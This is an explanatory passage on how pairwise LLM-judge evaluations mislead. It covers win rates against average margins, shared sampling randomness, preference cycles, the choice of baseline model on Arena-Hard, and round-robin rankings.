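A model that wins 60% of comparisons is still worse on average if its typical loss is more than 1.5 times (60/40) as large as its typical win. For example, model A might write slightly better explanations than model B but often break the JSON format that a company's software requires, so the company would be better off with B.

Calculating an average difference requires the judge to score quality on a numerical scale, which is harder than deciding which answer is better. Arena-Hard's five verdicts are a compromise, since they give extra weight to large losses. Using the size of each win or loss also reduces the number of prompts a test needs. In a simulation by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a statistical test that used these margins needed 930 prompts to detect a small difference between two models, while one that counted only wins and losses needed 1,143.

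The margin also matters when models sample their answers. Most chatbots choose each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce better and worse answers. Suppose model X's answers to a prompt are equally likely to be worth 2, 4 or 6 points, and model Y's are equally likely to be worth 1, 3 or 5. If the two models' answers are independent, X wins 67% of the time. If X's worst, middle and best answers are always paired with Y's worst, middle and best, X wins every time. X is one point better on average in both cases, but its win rate changes with how the answers are paired.

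Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) proved in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that win rates can change when models share the same random numbers for choosing tokens, even though sharing them does not change how often each model gives a particular answer. With more than two models, the ranking can change too. Both effects can persist with unlimited samples. In experiments with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, win rates from a model judge differed between shared and independent random numbers. Average scores on tests with known answers are the same under both methods.

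### Cycles and the choice of opponent

Majority preferences can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This does not require an inconsistent judge. Suppose a test has equal numbers of three kinds of prompt, and a perfect judge gives three models these scores:

| Prompts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Code | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Letters | 2 | 1 | 3 |

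Model A beats model B on explanations and letters, B beats model C on explanations and code, and C beats A on code and letters. A wins 67% of its comparisons with B, as does B with C and C with A, although all three have the same average score.

The ranking depends on which model is the baseline. Against B, A has a win rate of 67% and C has 33%, so A appears better than C. In a direct comparison, C would beat A 67% of the time. B ranks first when C is the baseline, and C ranks first when A is.

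Changing the mix of prompts can remove the cycle. If explanations made up 60% of the test and the other two kinds 20% each, A would beat B on 80% of prompts and C on 60%. No model would have improved, but A would now be the clear winner. A company that mostly needs code would still do better with B.

Complete cycles between models seem to be rare. Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for them among 20 models on AlpacaEval in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). In groups of three models, GPT-4 Turbo gave contradictory verdicts on 4% to 8% of individual prompts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 21% to 23%. After averaging over all the prompts and both orders, they found no complete cycle with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. However, the sizes of the win rates were still inconsistent enough that the ranking changed with the baseline.

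Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how the choice of baseline affects rankings on the current version of Arena-Hard. They compared 22 models with one another on all 750 prompts, then checked how closely the ranking from each single baseline matched the ranking from all the comparisons. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and Gemma 3 27B as the baseline, only 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in a different order from the full ranking. With OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, as the baseline, 21 pairs were in a different order. Changing the baseline affected the results about as much as changing the judge.

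A very strong baseline works badly because it wins too often. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which two models both lose gives little evidence of which is better. If one model is better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, a test needs 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With o3 as the baseline, only 45% of prompts separate a typical pair, so the test would need about 1,370 prompts in total. With o3 Mini, the best baseline in this respect, it would need about 1,010, still more than Arena-Hard has. The researchers recommend a baseline of middling strength.

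The same study casts doubt on how well earlier checks against Chatbot Arena still apply. Li and colleagues' 2024 results implied that Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena ranked roughly one in ten pairs of models differently. For the 22 newer models, the figure was about one in four, averaged over all the baselines. The judge, prompts and models had all changed, and the newer models may be closer in strength, which would make their order harder to determine.

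Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin, which compares every model with every other and combines the results with a Bradley–Terry fit. On AlpacaEval, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. To reduce the number of comparisons, they also propose matching each new model with opponents of similar strength, which would take 5 sets of comparisons instead of 19 on a leaderboard of 20 models.

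Win rates from a round-robin don't depend on a single baseline, but they still depend on which models compete. In the example with three models, A, B and C would each win half their matches overall. If a developer then entered an exact copy of C, B's average win rate would rise to 56%, because B usually beats C, and A's would fall to 44%. B would rank above A, although A would still win 67% of its matches against B.
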